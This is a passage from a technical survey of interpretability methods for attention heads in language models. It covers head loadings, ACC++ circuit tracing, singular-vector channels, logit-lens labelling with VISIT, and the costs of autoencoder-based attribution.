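Knowing why a head attended is useful only if that head affected the prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore split each edge of the graph among the heads. For a source feature $f_s$ at one position and a target feature $f_t$ at another, the share due to head $h$, its head loading, is

$$z_s\, z_t\; a_{ts}^{h}\; \big(f_s W_V^h W_O^h f_t^{\top}\big)$$

The attention weight $a_{ts}^h$ comes from the attention map. The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit converts the source feature into the target feature, so a head with a large attention weight can still have a loading near zero.

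This calculation works only between neighbouring layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass each layer through any head or stay in the residual stream, so there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes across ten layers. To avoid tracing them all, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. With this method, influences through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being studied.

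### Aunt Sally and the yellow banana

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end combined a rule to attend to any name with a rule to attend to names of aunts and uncles. Heads in earlier layers had marked "Sally" as the token after "Aunt". The scores of these earlier heads came mainly from a first-name feature at "Sally" matching a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

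In a second case, the researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In both versions, the graph traced the answer back to fairly generic features of the word "banana", but through different heads. What the researchers call concordance heads carried the edge in the yellow version, and discordance heads carried it in the red version. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. The pair of "red" and "banana" features had the opposite effect.

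To test this explanation, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one head of either kind also changed the answer. The same heads seemed to check "18+5=23", using a feature for numbers five apart.

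An ablation could have shown that these heads matter, but not that they respond to whether two properties fit together. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property the heads can check. In the multiple-choice example, they found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on option B. They could not trace in detail how the model computed that feature, because the relevant inputs came from the part of the hidden states that the autoencoders failed to reproduce.

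### Attention causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) address the same question without training autoencoders. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the fewest earlier components, and the smallest subspace (set of directions), such that the head would not have attended there without those components writing to that subspace.

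The softmax makes this hard to solve, because each weight depends on every score in the row. They replace the weight with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the others. For a position $i$ with $i$ permitted sources,

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{k \ne j} s_{ik}$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention is 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Any token with more than an even share of the attention has positive relative attention. Because the formula is linear, relative attention can be divided exactly among the components that contributed to it.

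The candidate directions come from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. This standard technique rewrites the score as a sum over pairs of directions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} \sigma_r\, (x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair $(u_r, v_r)$ acts as a channel with strength $\sigma_r$, and a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 of them. Franco and Crovella build on *Talking Heads*, which found that models write features into small subspaces that later layers read. They keep the smallest set of channels that accounts for the relative attention. They then split the hidden state into the outputs of earlier heads and blocks, and keep the smallest set of those. By repeating the search for each head they find, they trace a circuit back towards the input using a single run of the model.

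They tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using the indirect-object task and two others. A few channels were usually enough. Removing the signals in those channels changed the models' performance, even though it barely changed the direction of the hidden states. The circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits from patching-based methods did, but this agreement is limited evidence because the published circuits may be incomplete.

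The method also found signals that produce attention sinks, and many heads appeared to share them. Researchers can remove or strengthen these upstream signals, which the sink's stripe on the attention map doesn't show.

### Why the method needed correcting

Relative attention can be positive even when a token gets little attention. With scores of 2, 3 and −5, the first token's relative attention is 2 − (−1) = 3, because the very low third score pulls the average of the other two scores down to −1. But the first token's attention weight is only 27 per cent, less than an even share.

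Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore work with the attention weight itself. Their version, ACC++, removes signals until the weight falls below a threshold, such as 2.5 times an even share. For a row with 15 permitted sources, that is 0.167. To decide what to remove first, it increases all the scores gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each signal's effect on the weight along the way:

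$$\text{credit}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_{cj} - \sum_k C_{ck}\, p_k(t)\Big)\,dt$$

Here $C_{ck}$ is what signal $c$ adds to the score of source $k$, and $p_k(t)$ is the weight on that source at stage $t$. A signal that raises every score by the same amount gets no credit because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Most of the signals ACC++ found used a single channel. Its circuits had fewer components and connections than those of the original method, but agreed with published circuits about as well. Removing the signals ACC++ found affected the indirect-object task much more than removing random ones. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement, since setting it at a lower multiple of an even share gives a larger circuit. ACC++ also doesn't trace what made a feed-forward block write a signal.

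Both versions assume that a head's channels correspond to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a small artificial model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions. They trained a head to attend when the query token contained one feature and the key token contained another. The head's strongest channel lined up with those two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only slightly.

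Channels within a head are always at right angles to one another, so several can match separate features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. Nobody knows the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the researchers could test only the indirect prediction that a few channels should account for most of a head's attention. The prediction held, but a channel can still be a mixture of features.

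### One head with different inputs

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to revisit the indirect-object task with 3,000 prompts, which varied in wording and in whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair. The circuits fell into two clear groups by name order in GPT-2 small, but grouped mainly by wording in Pythia-160M.

Head 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals at the final "to". In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head wrote the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the features matched. When the correct name came first, this feature didn't help, and head 9.9 relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

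In both cases, the attention map has a bright cell between "to" and the right name, and an ablation would show that the head matters. Neither the map nor the ablation would show that the head found the name in two different ways. The labels are less certain than the difference between the signals, because a language model wrote the labels from text that activated each signal. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive.

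A similar pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits also differed more between less closely related languages, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Putting words to what a head moves

Another way to describe a vector is to list the words it would promote. A language model multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from inside the model. Katz and Belinkov (2023) used it in *VISIT* to label the vectors that heads move, and built an interactive graph from the results.

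They first checked where the labels make sense. On 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium had answered correctly, they compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each head's output with those for the whole attention block, the layer and the final prediction. Without the head's output matrix $W_O$, the lists overlapped no more than chance would predict. With it, they overlapped more in deeper layers, apart from a drop near the last layer. A value vector therefore has to pass through $W_O$ before anyone reads words from it.

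Only the few heads with the longest outputs shared many tokens with the whole block. Within a head, the value vectors with the highest attention weights were the most similar to its output, partly because the output is the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention.

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the graph of one layer shows a head labelled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and another labelled "cities". The logit lens gave "Tokyo" a probability below 1 per cent before the attention block and 25 per cent after it. An attention map would show a link to "Japan", whereas the labels suggest what information the head moved from that token.

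Katz and Belinkov also ran the Mary-and-John sentence through GPT-2 small. The graph showed heads that promote "Mary" and a negative name mover in layer 10 that ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues had needed interventions to find these roles. Katz and Belinkov present their tool as a way to speed up such work, not replace it, because labeling a head doesn't test its causal effect.

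The same example shows how a label can mislead. In layer 10, the attention block's output was labelled "John", its top token, while the correct name, "Mary", had a probability of about 2 per cent. After the model added this output to the residual stream, the probability of "Mary" was almost 93 per cent.

Many features, such as "second item in a parallel pair", also have no single token that stands for them, and a vector that only affects where a later head attends needn't promote any sensible word. Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* reports that the signals responsible for sinks lie in the directions that the vocabulary matrices amplify least. Suppose a vector has a component of 0.5 in a direction that the output matrix multiplies by 10, and a component of 20 in a direction it multiplies by 0.01. The first contributes 5 to the token scores and the second 0.2,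 so the label mostly describes the smaller part of the vector.

Katz and Belinkov list further limits. Counting shared tokens treats synonyms as unrelated. The graph shows only the strongest connections, so it may omit weaker ones that matter. They tested only GPT-type models on English text.

### Jobs shared across heads

Head 9.9 does one job using different signals. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella cite work by Ahmad and colleagues, who found that a single head can also run several independent computations at once. Changing one channel could switch a computation on or off. Ablating the whole head would remove them all, so the damage could not be attributed to any one of them.

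One job can also be spread over many heads. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

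*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured how widely influence is spread across GPT-2's heads by counting the heads that carry the edges of an attribution graph. For a prompt about the opposite of "large", with "small" as the predicted next token, more than forty heads carried the edges. After extra training that pushed most attention weights to zero, five did. Across edges, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 per cent of the influence. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model, not the original.

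Nam et al. (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, learned a gate for every head in several Llama 3 models and sorted the heads into those that help a task, interfere with it or make no difference. They found that several small sets of heads were each enough for the same task, and that a head's role depended on which other heads were active. Anyone who says "this head does the copying" therefore needs to specify the state of the rest of the model.

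Some effects depend on fewer heads. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) could suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in a model's output by editing as few as 1 per cent of its heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about ten, few enough to study individually.

### What the extra detail costs

The list of feature pairs depends on which features the autoencoder has learned. If a different autoencoder had merged the two features at "Sue" into one, the score would still be 4.0, but the list would have only two entries, 3.2 for "Mary" and 0.8 for the name of an aunt or uncle, and would no longer show the two separate matches. Singular vectors don't depend on the choice of autoencoder because they come from the model's own weights, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

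*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds matching features without an autoencoder or any training. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead replaces attention layers with many smaller units. It recovers a clear induction circuit in a two-layer model, though that model was too limited to show much else.

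Reconstruction error is another problem, and it affects both sides of an attention score. If the features reproduce 90 per cent of the relevant part of the query-side state and 90 per cent of the key-side state, the feature pairs cover only 81 per cent of the score. Attribution graphs represent what the features miss with error nodes, one for each layer and position. Errors also build up along a path. If 95 per cent of the influence passes through features at each of 12 steps, only 54 per cent travels the whole path without passing through an error node.

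*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this with a replacement score, the share of the input tokens' influence on the prediction that passes through no error nodes. Its new transcoder scored 0.04 higher than a comparable design with the same number of active features. A high score means that features account for most of the graph's influence, but not that the features are labeled correctly or that a graph built with frozen attention weights explains where the heads attended.

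Computing time rises quickly with the level of detail. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score for that pair has 2,500 feature terms, and a full analysis repeats this for every head and pair of positions of interest. The autoencoders or transcoders also need training first. *Cross-Layer TopK* used 100 prompts to compare its designs and calls even that a substantial evaluation, because each graph requires a full run of the replacement model and then a calculation for every active feature at every position. ACC++ needs no such training and only one run of the model per prompt, so Franco and colleagues could trace thousands of prompts.
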